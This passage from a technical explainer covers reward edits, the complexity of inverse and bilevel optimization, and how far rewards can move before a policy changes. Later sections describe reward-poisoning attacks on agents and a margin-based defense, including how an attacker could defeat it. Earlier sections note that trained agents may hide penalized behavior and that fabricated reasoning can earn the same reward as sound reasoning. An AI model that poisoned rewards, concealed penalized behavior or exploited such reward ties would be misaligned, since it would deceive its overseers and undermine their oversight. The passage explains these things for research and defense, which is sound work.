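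In the one-state example, lowering only the forbidden action's reward, from 5 to 2.6, achieves the margin. This edit has an L1 size of 2.4, the same as the edit that changes both rewards, but its L2 size is 2.4 instead of 1.70. A penalty of 1,000 would produce the same behavior with an edit hundreds of times larger.

The required penalty grows if the damage comes long after the mistake. A car may be going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian, even though it hasn't hit anyone yet. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate a sufficient penalty for environments without randomness. They assume that a violation happens at most $H$ steps after it becomes unavoidable, and that the agent then receives $-p$ at every step forever. A safe action is always better if

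$$p > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

The formula compares the best case for an unsafe action, $H$ steps of the highest reward before the penalties begin, with the worst case for a safe one, the lowest reward forever. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.11 when $H$ = 1, 1.87 when $H$ = 10, and 193 when $H$ = 50.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that if the dynamics are deterministic and the rewards are bounded, some finite penalty always makes the optimal behavior safe wherever safety is possible. Every larger penalty also works, without making the agent worse at the task. But they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be preferable in practice, because a very large one can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve.

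When actions have random outcomes, a large penalty can also deter an agent from permitted behavior that risks leading to the forbidden one. Suppose the robot's owner penalizes it by $p$ whenever it touches the grass, and the robot has a 1% chance of slipping onto the grass as it steps onto the path. Crossing the lawn is worth $10 - p$, the path is worth $9 - 0.01p$, and the road is worth 8.1. The robot takes the path if $p$ is between about 1.01 and 90. Above 90, it takes the road to avoid the chance of slipping. If the road carried the same risk, the robot would keep using the path until $p$ passed 900, and would then stay at the gate and deliver nothing.

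Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty for random environments in which reaching an unsafe state ends the task. It is at least

$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min}) \cdot \frac{T}{\kappa},$$

where $T$ is the longest expected time to finish under any policy that eventually does, and κ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, $T$ = 20 and κ = 0.5, the formula gives 44. If the agent has little control and κ is 0.01, it gives 2,200. They prove that any penalty beyond this level makes the optimal policy minimize the chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are.

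That is stricter than most designers would demand, because no amount of task reward can justify an avoidable risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that it produces very risk-averse policies. In their test on a grid with lava, the agent fell in too often when the penalty was small and took longer to learn when it was large. On a harder task, a simulated robot that estimated the penalty during training had far fewer collisions than robots trained with standard methods, but earned less reward.

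No fixed penalty is sufficient if rewards have no upper limit, because a large enough reward can always outweigh it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) recommends avoiding penalties for this reason. Its agent keeps two sets of Q-values, one for violations and one for reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward from among those with the fewest expected violations. This removes the need to set a penalty, but a designer who controls only the reward can't use this method because it changes how the agent makes decisions.

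Penalties are also less reliable for agents that don't optimize exactly. Many training methods add a bonus for randomness, so the agent keeps some probability on every action. *Viability of Future Actions*, a 2025 paper on such agents, proves that a large enough penalty can make violations as rare as the designer likes. But a finite penalty no longer guarantees that the agent avoids violations entirely, as it can without the bonus.

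A penalty may also fail to capture what the designer wants. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes agents that had to reach a goal without hitting pillars. The agents kept farther from the pillars when given an extra reward term, modeled on a repulsive field around each pillar, than when the collision penalty was raised from 0.2 to 5 or 10. The collision penalty applies only on contact, so it is the same for a near miss as for a path far from the pillar.

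In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found that the choice of replacement behavior matters for language-model agents too. When they penalized bad actions without rewarding task completion, success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid a bad action is to do nothing. Keeping the task reward alongside the penalties prevented this. On a benchmark of shell commands, the combination cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was 10%, compared with 12% for training on the task reward alone, a difference within the noise.

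Adding the penalty to the task reward didn't reliably produce agents that both followed the rules and finished the task. Li and Shi also had to reward the compliant action and show the agents a few examples of it, since training can only reinforce actions that an agent sometimes takes. An exact optimizer would have found the compliant action without the extra reward or the examples. A trained agent may also learn to hide a penalized behavior instead of giving it up.

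## When is the smallest edit hard to compute?

A convex program can find the smallest reward change that forces one chosen policy, but finding the smallest change that forbids a behavior is NP-hard. The rest of inverse optimization has a similar mix of easy and hard problems.

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by difficulty. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. "Can a van visit all these shops in under five hours?" is in NP, because a tour that takes less than five hours proves the "yes". coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Does every tour take at least five hours?" is in coNP, because a single faster tour proves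 the "no". A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. Every question in P is also in NP. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that whether the two classes are equal is a famous open problem, and most researchers believe they differ.

### A forward solver is enough

Suppose the designer has chosen a complete target and can change the objective freely. Ahuja and Orlin proved that if an algorithm solves the forward problem in polynomial time for every linear objective, then the inverse problem can also be solved in polynomial time under the L1 and L-infinity norms.

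This holds even though the inverse problem has one constraint for every rival solution, and there may be far too many rivals to list. An algorithm doesn't need the list, because it can use the forward solver to test any objective it proposes. If the target is as good as the solver's answer under that objective, the target is optimal and all the constraints hold. Otherwise, the solver's answer is a rival whose constraint is violated. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver had shown that such a test is enough to solve a linear program in polynomial time, even when the program has exponentially many constraints.

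Their proof relies on the ellipsoid method, a theoretical tool that few people use in practice. A simpler procedure, the cutting-plane algorithm, uses the same test:

1. Propose the objective nearest to the original that satisfies every constraint found so far. In the first round there are no constraints, so propose the original objective.
2. Solve the forward problem under the proposed objective.
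3. If the target is as good as the solver's answer, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the constraint that the target must be at least as good as that answer, and return to step 1.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can carry 6 kg and chooses the parcels with the highest total reward. Parcel A weighs 3 kg and has a reward of 8, B is 2 kg with a reward of 4, C is 4 kg with a reward of 10, and D is 3 kg with a reward of 5. The robot can carry four of the possible pairs, but never three parcels. Its owner wants it to take A and B, and measures the edit in L1.

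| Proposed rewards for A, B, C, D | A and B | B and C | A and D | B and D | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 10, 5 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 9 | A ≥ C |
| 8, 4, 8, 5 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 9 | B ≥ D |
| 8, 4, 8, 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | none |

Under the original rewards, the solver returns B and C. The target can match this pair only if A's reward is at least as high as C's, and one of the smallest edits that achieves this is cutting C from 10 to 8. The solver then returns A and D, so B's reward must also be at least as high as D's. Cutting D from 5 to 4 satisfies this new constraint, and on the third call the solver finds nothing better than the target.

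The final edit has size 3. No smaller edit can work, because each proposal is the nearest objective that satisfies only some of the constraints, and satisfying all of them takes an edit at least as large. After the first constraint, the owner knew the edit must be at least 2. The final edit is also larger than the target's original gap of 2. The robot could gain 2 by swapping A for C, or 1 by swapping B for D, but both swaps together would exceed the weight limit. No single rival is therefore enough to determine the size of the edit, unlike in the shortest-path problem, where the smallest L1 edit equals the gap.

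If the owner wants the target to beat every other choice by a margin, the solver has to find the best alternative to the target, because the target may already be the best choice but not by enough.

### When the forward problem is itself hard

Packing parcels is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general because the robot can't carry part of a parcel. Many practical problems combine whole-number variables, such as whether to carry a parcel, with continuous ones. The cutting-plane algorithm still works for them, but every round requires solving a hard problem.

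Bulut and Ralphs determined how hard the inverse problem is in this setting. They compared three questions about the forward problem with the same three questions about the inverse problem:

| Question | Forward problem | Inverse problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is some solution at least this good? | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is every solution at best this good? | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this exactly the optimal value? | DP-complete | DP-complete |

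A solution to the inverse problem is an edit that makes the target optimal, and smaller edits are better. DP contains questions that combine an NP question with a coNP question, where the answer is "yes" only if both parts have the answer "yes". For example, confirming that the best tour takes exactly five hours requires showing that a five-hour tour exists and that no tour is faster.

The first row reflects how hard it is to check an edit. Someone given an edit of size 3 still has to rule out every rival that might beat the target under the new objective, and there is probably no short proof that the edit works. It is easier to prove that no edit of a given size is enough. Bulut and Ralphs show that a small set of rivals proves it, with at most one more rival than there are variables. In the parcel example, two rivals, B with C and A with D, are enough to prove that no edit of size 2.5 works.

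Deciding whether a permitted edit can make the target optimal is hard even when the permitted size is zero, because this means deciding whether the target is already optimal. Bulut and Ralphs's proof uses targets that may not be feasible, but the problem is also hard when the target is feasible. One can add a dummy option with a known value to a hard optimization problem. Deciding whether the dummy is optimal is then equivalent to deciding whether any real option beats that value.

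The inverse problem is about as hard as the forward problem. If "yes" answers have short proofs in one, "no" answers have them in the other, but finding the exact optimum belongs to the same complexity class for both. Under the L1 and L-infinity norms, a polynomial number of calls to a forward solver is enough to find the smallest edit.

In practice, even a moderate number of calls can take too long. Dropping the whole-number requirement would make each call faster, but the resulting edit can be arbitrarily far from the right one. In *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, Bodur, Chan and Zhu save time by accepting rivals that aren't the best. Any solution that beats the target gives a valid constraint, so their algorithm first looks for one near the target, inside a "trust region" that limits the total difference between the two solutions. The limit starts at 1 and doubles whenever the region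 contains no rival that beats the target. The algorithm also removes the limit at regular intervals, because an important rival may be far away. An additional rule stops a search after five seconds if it has already found a rival that beats the target.

Nearby rivals also tend to give stronger constraints. On problems where the classical algorithm needed more than 250 constraints, the version with trust regions needed about a tenth as many. Bodur and colleagues tested the methods on 219 inverse problems with up to 11,700 variables and allowed one hour for each:

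| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Classical cutting planes | 66 |
| Trust regions | 99 |
| Early stopping | 107 |
| Trust regions and early stopping | 134 |
| Both, with some variables held at the target's values | 136 |

No method solved the other 83 cases. The algorithm eventually has to solve the full forward problem to confirm that no alternative is better than the target, and in many of the unsolved cases the searches became much slower as the region grew. This difficulty does not arise in an MDP, because its Q-values show whether a policy is optimal without a search through distant alternatives.

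### When the designer specifies only part of the target

A planner may want the best route to cross a certain bridge but not care about the rest of the route. Chan and colleagues describe this as a partial inverse problem, in which the planner fixes some of the target's variables and looks for an objective that makes at least one matching solution optimal. The planner therefore has to choose the rest of the target while editing the costs. As in the problem of forbidding a behavior, the acceptable objectives form a union of optimality cones, here one for each way to complete the target.

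This freedom can make an easy problem hard. According to Buchheim and Duer, the assignment problem, in which a manager matches workers to jobs, was the first tractable problem where researchers found this effect. When each cost can change only within limits, the manager can find the smallest edit for a complete matching in polynomial time, but finding it is NP-hard when the target specifies only some of the pairs. Ley and Merkert proved that for shortest paths on networks of one-way links, even deciding whether any edit achieves a partial target is NP-hard.

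Buchheim and Duer study linear programs in which the planner can adjust the constraints' right-hand sides as well as the costs. When the constraints are equations in nonnegative variables, an efficient algorithm can decide whether some adjustment makes a complete target solution optimal. The same question is NP-complete if the planner specifies only one variable of the target, because a partial target doesn't determine which constraints have slack.

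One extra requirement can make the smallest edit hard to compute. *Combinatorial Algorithms for Partial Inverse Min-Max Spanning Tree Problem* (2026) reports an earlier result for a partial inverse problem that is solvable in polynomial time when the target specifies one edge of a network. When the target specifies two or more edges, the problem is APX-hard, which means that even getting within some fixed percentage of the optimum is NP-hard.

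### Six requirements on a spanning tree

In *Subset-Constrained Inverse Matroid Optimization*, Bérczi and colleagues worked out which requirements are easy and which are hard for a class of problems on matroids. The best-known example is the spanning tree. Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable, and every possible link has a value. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the towns without forming a loop, and the company wants the tree with the highest total value. It can find one by going through the links from most to least valuable and keeping each link that doesn't close a loop. Matroids are the set systems in which this greedy method always works, and a basis is the general matroid's counterpart of a spanning tree.

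Now mark some of the links, and call a tree marked if all its links are marked. Bérczi and colleagues consider six things that a designer might require of the marked trees:

| Requirement | L-infinity | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one marked tree is among the best | Polynomial | Strongly NP-hard |
| Every marked tree is among the best | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| The marked trees are exactly the best trees | Polynomial | Polynomial |
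| No marked tree is among the best | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Some marked tree is not among the best | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| The best trees are not exactly the marked trees | Polynomial | Polynomial |

A problem is "strongly" NP-hard if it is hard even when all its numbers are small. Under the last four requirements, some trees must be strictly better than others, so Bérczi and colleagues restrict those versions to whole-number values, which has the same effect as a margin of 1.

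A designer who wants some optimal tree to avoid a forbidden set of links can use the first requirement by marking all the other links. Under L-infinity, an optimal edit raises the value of every marked link by δ and lowers every other value by δ. All spanning trees of a network have the same number of links, so this edit raises the value of every marked tree equally and doesn't change which one is best. The designer can therefore take the best marked tree as the target and solve an ordinary inverse problem for it. That problem is simple because δ is half the largest gain from swapping one link of the target for a link outside it.

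Under L1, every changed link adds to the size of the edit, so the choice of tree matters. Bérczi and colleagues prove hardness by turning the Steiner tree problem into an editing problem. A Steiner tree connects a chosen set of towns, called terminals, and may pass through other towns. Deciding whether $k$ links are enough to build one is NP-complete.

In the editing problem, every link in the original network is marked and has a value of 0. Far more than $k$ parallel unmarked links, each with a value of 1, join every pair of terminals. The best trees now use the new links to connect the terminals. The designer wants a marked tree to be among the best and has an L1 budget of $k$.

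There are too many copies of the new links to lower them all, so at least one copy between each pair of terminals keeps its value of 1. If the marked tree connected those terminals by a path that included a link worth less than 1, replacing that link with the copy would give a better tree. Every link on the marked tree's paths between terminals must therefore be worth at least 1, and raising each one from 0 adds at least 1 to the size of the edit. Those links form a Steiner tree, so the budget is sufficient only if a Steiner tree with at most $k$ links exists. Conversely, raising the links of such a tree to 1 always works. The L1 size of the smallest edit therefore equals the number of links in the smallest Steiner tree.

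For the same network, the smallest edit is trivial to find under L-infinity. Raising every marked link to 0.5 and lowering every other link to 0.5 makes all trees equally good, with an edit of size 0.5.

The smallest edit is easy to compute under both norms when no marked tree may be among the best. Under L1, unless the original values already meet this requirement, some optimal edit raises the value of at most one unmarked link, so an algorithm can consider those links one at a time. The edit is also easy to compute when every marked tree must be among the best, because the acceptable objectives then form the intersection of the marked trees' optimality cones, which is convex, instead of their union. Bérczi and colleagues show that a forward solver is enough to handle this second requirement in optimization problems beyond matroids.

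The table shows that forbidding something isn't always harder than requiring it. Ruling out trees made entirely of marked links is easy because a single unmarked link is enough to exclude them all. Avoiding every forbidden link is hard under L1 because the designer has to build a whole replacement tree, and one link can help connect several terminals. Admissible policy teaching is similar because raising the reward of one state can prevent forbidden actions in several others. In both problems, the hard part is finding the combination of changes that has the greatest effect for its size.

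### Setting tolls

While the designer in an inverse problem only wants a small edit, the leader in a general bilevel program has an objective that depends on the follower's response, and so must choose which response to aim for. Solving such a program is NP-hard even when both levels are linear programs. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, credit Jeroslow with the first proof and show that the problem remains hard when the leader controls a single number between 0 and 1. In their construction, the base-3 digits of this number determine the follower's best response, which goes through every combination of zeros and ones as the number varies.

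Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, attributes the hardness to the number of possible responses. The follower's best response is easy to compute once the leader has made a decision. But the follower's problem can have exponentially many corner solutions, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always tell whether one of them would give the leader a good enough result. The problem becomes tractable if the number of variables or constraints in the follower's problem is fixed.

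Toll-setting is the classic example. Labbé, Marcotte and Savard introduced it to model a company that owns some of the roads in a network and sets tolls to maximize its revenue, knowing that drivers will take the cheapest route. Suppose the company owns two roads, with tolls $t_1$ and $t_2$, and a driver has four routes:

| Route | Cost to the driver |
|---|---|
| No toll roads | 12 |
| Road 1 only | 5 + t₁ |
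| Road 2 only | 5 + t₂ |
| Both roads | 3 + t₁ + t₂ |

Without tolls, the driver would use both roads. To keep the driver on that route, the company can charge at most 2 for each road, or 4 in total, because a higher toll on either one would make it cheaper to skip that road. The company earns more by making road 2 prohibitively expensive, because it can then charge 7 for road 1 before the driver switches to the free route.

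Finding the best tolls for a given route is easy because it takes only a linear program, much like an inverse problem. The government in the hazardous-cargo example had this easier task because it chose the routes before setting the tolls. The company also has to choose the route, and with 20 toll roads the driver can have more than a million combinations to choose from.

According to *Negative Prices in Network Pricing Games* (2019), Labbé and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard for a single driver when tolls have lower bounds, and later work proved this without the lower bounds. Joret's *Stackelberg Network Pricing is Hard to Approximate* (2008) proves that the problem is also APX-hard. *An Approximation Algorithm for Stackelberg Network Pricing*, by Roch, Marcotte and Savard, gives an efficient algorithm whose revenue is within a factor of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 m + 1$ of the optimum,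 where $m$ is the number of toll roads. With 64 toll roads the factor is 4, so the company is guaranteed at least a quarter of the best possible revenue. According to Sugishita and Carvalho, the exact problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of tolls is fixed, although a general linear bilevel program is hard even with a single leader variable.

### When the follower's problem is hard too

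A driver can find the cheapest route quickly, but some followers have to solve an NP-complete problem. Grüne, Henke and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games*, study a follower who packs a knapsack while the leader offers incentives for certain items. The leader earns a profit, minus the incentive, on each of those items the follower takes. They show that this problem is equivalent to a pricing problem and is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$. For problems in this class, the question is whether the leader has a choice such that every alternative open to the follower passes a quick check. The same result holds for more than 50 other follower problems, including planning a tour through a set of cities.

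Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026), in *Linear Objective Problems*, explain that under standard assumptions, no efficient procedure can translate a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem into an integer program of polynomial size. Practitioners usually attack NP-complete problems by writing such a program and passing it to a commercial solver, so this approach fails here. They also explain that these hardness results used to require a separate proof for each problem because standard hardness proofs preserve whether a solution exists, but a bilevel problem also depends on which solutions are optimal.

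Whether the designer has fixed the target therefore matters at both levels of difficulty:

| Forward problem | The designer has fixed the target | The designer also chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable in polynomial time | Polynomial for routes, trees and policies | Can be NP-hard, as with tolls, forbidden links under L1 and admissible policies |
| NP-complete | coNP-complete to check an edit's size, for general integer programs | Can be Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as with knapsack pricing |

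The middle column assumes that the designer can change the objective freely. The last column shows what can happen, but not what happens in every case. For example, choosing a tree under L-infinity is easy, and so is choosing an action when actions don't affect later states.

When choosing the best target is hard, a designer can still compare a short list of targets, as with the three routes across town. But a target left off the list might have needed a much smaller edit.

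## How far can a reward move before behavior changes?

An inverse problem finds the smallest change that moves an objective into the target's optimality cone. Sensitivity analysis instead starts with an objective inside the current solution's cone and measures the distance to the cone's boundary. The solution stays optimal under any error in the objective smaller than that distance.

The smallest change that moves an objective out of a cone is easier to compute than the smallest change that moves it in, because the objective only has to violate the condition for one rival to leave, but has to satisfy the conditions for all rivals at once to enter. We can therefore divide each rival's gap by the dual norm, as in the formula for one rival, and keep the smallest result. Forbidding a behavior is harder because admissible policy teaching has to rule out every policy that takes a forbidden action,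 whereas here only the current solution has to stop being optimal.

### Changing one cost at a time

Solvers for linear programs report part of the answer automatically. The *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022) describes two numbers for each coefficient of the objective, the lowest and highest values the coefficient can take while the current basis stays optimal. A basis is a choice of constraints that determines one corner of the feasible set. If several bases describe the same corner, the solution may stay optimal beyond the reported range.

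In the grain example, supplier 1 charges 3 per ton and supplier 2 charges 5. This procedure, called cost ranging, shows that with the other price fixed, the buyer has no reason to switch until supplier 1's price rises above 5 or supplier 2's falls below 3. If both prices move, a change of 1 in each is enough to tie them at 4.

The three-route network has the same problem. Either link of the fastest route, A, could alone become 2 minutes slower without changing the best route. Yet errors of half a minute on every link at once can tie A with C, and the ranges for individual links don't show this.

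Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, credit Wendell with the tolerance approach, which finds the largest percentage by which all the coefficients can be wrong at the same time without changing the optimal solution. For the grain prices, this is 25%, since 3 × 1.25 = 5 × 0.75. If only one price changes, the lower can rise by 67% or the higher can fall by 40%. Xu and Burer (2015), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis of the Optimal Value of Linear Programming*, say that if the constraints' right-hand sides are uncertain too, even the best and worst possible optimal costs are hard to compute in general.

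### The stability radius

In combinatorial optimization, a solution's stability radius is the largest error under which it stays optimal. Friedlander (2026) proves in *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem* that this radius equals the distance to the boundary of the solution's optimality cone, and credits Sotskov and colleagues with the formula for the L-infinity norm.

For the assignment problem, suppose a rival plan gives different jobs to $k$ of the workers. It drops $k$ costs and adds $k$ others, so if every cost can be wrong by $r$, the comparison can be wrong by $2kr$. The radius is therefore

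$$\min_{\text{rivals}} \; \frac{\text{gap}}{2k}.$$

A rival plan that swaps two workers and costs 1 more than the current plan can tie with it if each cost is off by 0.25. A rival that moves 100 workers and costs 10 more can tie if each cost is off by only 0.05. The second-best plan is therefore not always the first to tie as the error grows. It is under L1, which limits the total error, because the radius then equals the smallest cost gap between the current plan and a rival.

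The radius can be arbitrarily small, but it is almost never zero. Ahmadi and colleagues show that ties occur only on finitely many hyperplanes, so if the feasible set is bounded, an objective drawn from a continuous distribution has a single optimum with probability one. When the costs include Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Friedlander estimates that the radius for $n$ workers is at least of order $\sigma/(n\sqrt{\log n})$ at any fixed confidence level, whatever the true costs are.

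In the worst case, all plans have the same true cost and the noise alone determines which one looks best. For 100 workers, Friedlander's limiting formula then gives an average radius of about 0.003σ, far smaller than the noise. Someone who measured the costs again would almost certainly get a different plan.

The radius also determines how much regularization we can add without changing the optimal plan. Friedlander considers a quadratic penalty that favors spreading each worker over several jobs. The plan stays exactly the same as long as the penalty's coefficient is at most twice the L-infinity radius.

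### How much error can a policy absorb?

For an agent in an MDP, suppose that no reward changes by more than δ. No Q-value of a fixed policy then changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), the same limit that Ma and colleagues use in their lower bound on the size of an edit. In the worst case, the Q-value of the policy's own action falls by that much while a rival's rises by as much, which closes a gap of 2δ/(1 − γ). The policy therefore stays optimal as long as

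$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \cdot (\text{its smallest gap}).$$

As with the inequalities for a target policy, it is enough to compare single actions.

In Ma and colleagues' two-state example, the agent stays, every gap is 1 and γ is 0.9, so the policy can absorb an error of at least 0.05 in every reward. It can't absorb more, as the following rewards show:

| Action | Original reward | Changed reward | New Q-value |
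|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 | 8.55 |

Staying and moving are now equally good in state A. With a slightly larger change, the agent would leave A and then stay in B forever. Making "move" optimal in both states takes a change of 0.5, ten times as much. A designer who knows only that an unwanted policy requires a large reward change could overestimate how stable the current policy is, since a smaller change may make the agent switch to a different one.

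The weights on the rewards explain why the tolerance is so small. The gap in A is

$$10\,s_A - m_A - 9\,s_B,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rewards for staying and $m_A$ is the reward for moving out of A. The weights have a total size of 20, so errors of 0.05 are enough to close a gap of 1. Under L1, the largest weight determines the radius, and lowering the reward for staying in A by 0.1 produces a tie.

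### Why do long horizons make behavior fragile?

With γ = 0.99, the gap in the two-state example is still 1, but the tolerance falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The agent gives up a reward of 1 only once by moving, because staying in B is as good as staying in A. But a small error in the rewards for staying counts at every step, so its total effect grows with γ while the gap stays the same.

An advantage that recurs at every step is more robust to reward errors. In the earlier example of two rooms, one gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0.9. The gap between their discounted total rewards grows with the horizon as fast as the effect of an error does, so the tolerance is 0.05 whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99.

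How much error it takes to change the policy also depends on how soon the agent's path rejoins the one it would otherwise have taken, because rewards after that point are the same on both paths and their errors cancel. If the two paths share no rewards before they rejoin after $k$ steps, the weights add up to $2(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1})$. For $k = 1$ the sum is 2, so errors of up to half the gap don't change the policy.

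The delivery robot lies between these extremes. Its choice between the lawn and the path has the same gap and discount factor as the two-state example, but the task ends soon and only three rewards affect the choice. The smallest L-infinity edit is therefore 0.345, about seven times the 0.05 that the general bound guarantees.

### When a few estimates determine many rewards

The bound allows every reward to be wrong independently, but in practice many rewards often depend on the same few estimates. Tan and Hartman therefore write each reward as a fixed amount plus known multiples of a few uncertain parameters. Each alternative action gives one linear condition on these parameters, so the set of parameter values for which a policy stays optimal is still convex.

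Their example is a store that can hold three items of a product. In each period, customers want zero, one or two items with equal probability. The manager estimates that placing an order costs $40 and that starting a period with an unfilled customer order costs $100. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to refill to three items whenever stock drops below two. Tan and Hartman calculate how wrong the estimates can be before that changes:

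| What may be wrong | Errors that leave the policy optimal |
|---|---|
| Ordering cost only | −46% to +4% |
| Backlog penalty only | −3% or any increase |
| Both, constant over time | up to 2% each |
| Both, varying over time | up to 1% each |

The decision with one item in stock is the easiest to change. Ordering two more items is worth only $0.85 more than waiting, in a total expected value of $858.50. Doubling the ordering cost would change this difference by $19.60, and removing the backlog penalty would change it by $30. If both estimates are wrong in the direction that favors waiting, the decision can change once each is off by 0.85/(19.6 + 30), or about 1.7%.

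Errors that vary over time have a larger effect because they cancel less. Waiting saves the cost of an order now but makes later orders more likely, so a constant error in the ordering cost affects both ordering now and waiting, and partly cancels when the two are compared. If today's order can cost more than expected while later ones cost less, the effect of a 100% error rises from $19.60 to $60.40.

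The action changes first at the reorder point, the stock level that separates ordering from waiting. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, studies policies like this, in which boundaries divide the states into regions with different best actions. If Q-values vary gradually from state to state, the two best actions have nearly equal values close to a boundary, so a small reward error shifts the boundary slightly and leaves the action unchanged elsewhere. The smallest gap between the two best Q-values indicates how large a reward change is needed to alter the first action, but altering most of the behavior may take a much larger change.

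Parts of the model other than the reward can also have a tolerance. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) covers agents that see their surroundings imperfectly. The problem is to find the largest error in the observation model under which a given policy is still safe to deploy.

A policy has no tolerance for reward changes when two actions are tied for best. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that an arbitrarily small change can then make either action the only best one, although the optimal Q-values barely move. Xu argues that ties are common when a language model earns reward only for a correct final answer, because a sound derivation and a fabricated one earn the same. Switching between them hardly changes the measured reward, but the switch matters because the reward omits something that people care about. Adding a bonus for randomness makes the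 model's behavior change gradually as the reward changes, but also makes that behavior more random.

### Why is a smallest edit fragile?

The smallest edit changes the rewards just enough for the target's value to exceed every alternative's by the margin ε. In Ma and colleagues' two-state test, the edited Q-values land exactly on the boundary of the region that the margin allows, so at least one alternative is only ε below the target, however large the edit was.

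For example, with a margin of 0.1 on Q-values, the smallest L-infinity edit that makes the agent move in both states changes every reward by 0.55. Moving then earns 0.55 and staying earns 0.45. An error of 0.05 in each reward, one-eleventh the size of the edit, can make the two equal and undo the edit's effect.

A designer can gain tolerance by making a larger edit. Suppose the edited reward should tolerate any error up to τ. The straight line from the original reward to the edited one then crosses the boundary of the target's cone at least τ away from the edited reward. The crossing point is also at least as far from the original as the smallest edit without a margin, so the edit must be at least τ larger than that minimum, under any norm. In the two-state example, an extra τ is enough, since a change of 0.5 produces a tie and a change of 0.5 + τ gives a tolerance of τ. An extra τ is also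 enough for routes and assignments under L-infinity if the planner can change costs freely, because moving every cost by a further τ in the target's favor adds τ to its radius.

### Using the margin to detect tampering

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that an attacker makes the smallest change to the reward, measured by L2 norm, that gives a target policy a score margin of ε. After such a change, some competing policies score below the target by exactly the same amount. They use this pattern to protect an agent that sees only the altered reward.

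The defender first finds the target, which is the best policy under the tampered reward. Next, the defender lists the actions that would put the agent exactly ε behind if it took them instead of the target's action in one state. The attacker may have had to hold these actions back. Let $\hat R$ be the tampered reward and let $\psi$ record the discounted fraction of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true reward must have the form

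$$R = \hat R + \sum_{(s,a)} \alpha_{s,a}\,\big(\psi^{(s,a)} - \psi^\dagger\big), \qquad \alpha_{s,a} \ge 0.$$

The sum runs over the listed actions. The vector $\psi^\dagger$ belongs to the target policy, and $\psi^{(s,a)}$ belongs to the neighboring policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$. The defender doesn't know how large the α's are, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case score.

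Planning for the worst case can require an agent to act at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a two-action example in which the worst case makes the agent's more likely choice worthless, so the best policy is to pick each action half the time.

The same happens in a simple tampering problem. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action 1, which is worth 4, and action 2, which is worth 0. An attacker who wants action 2 to win by a margin of 1 changes the rewards to 1.5 and 2.5. An undefended agent always picks action 2 and earns nothing. A defender who knows the margin infers that the true rewards are 1.5 + α and 2.5 − α for some α ≥ 0. If the agent chooses action 1 with probability $x$, its true average reward is

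$$2.5 - x + \alpha(2x - 1).$$

With $x$ at one half, the defense guarantees that the agent earns 2 for any α, half of the 4 it could have earned without the attack. A higher $x$ would lower this guarantee, and if $x$ were below one half, a large α could make the agent's result arbitrarily bad.

For larger MDPs, the defender can find the best policy with a linear program. This policy always scores at least as high under the true reward as under the tampered one. In two simulated environments, the attacker's target policies scored −0.26 and −1.75, while the best policies scored 0.45 and −0.70. The defense improved substantially on the target policies whenever the defender assumed a high enough upper limit on ε.

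If the attacker's margin exceeds that limit, the defense fails completely, because the defender concludes that nobody has changed the reward and the agent adopts the target policy. But a high limit can reduce what the agent earns when the rewards are genuine. If the rewards of 1.5 and 2.5 had been genuine, the suspicious agent would have earned 2 per choice instead of 2.5.

A wider margin also requires a larger edit from the attacker. With a margin of 1, the attack on the two actions has an L2 size of 3.54. The attacker needs an edit larger than 4.95 to get past a defender who expects margins of up to 3. Banihashem and colleagues leave open how the two sides should choose their margins when each anticipates the other.

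The defense also depends on recognizing exact ties. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the defense worked less well because it missed some of the actions the attacker had held back. Accepting approximate ties helped, but lowered performance when there was no noise. An attacker could presumably exploit this by changing the rewards slightly more, so that each competing action falls behind by a different amount.

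## When can no permitted edit produce the behavior?

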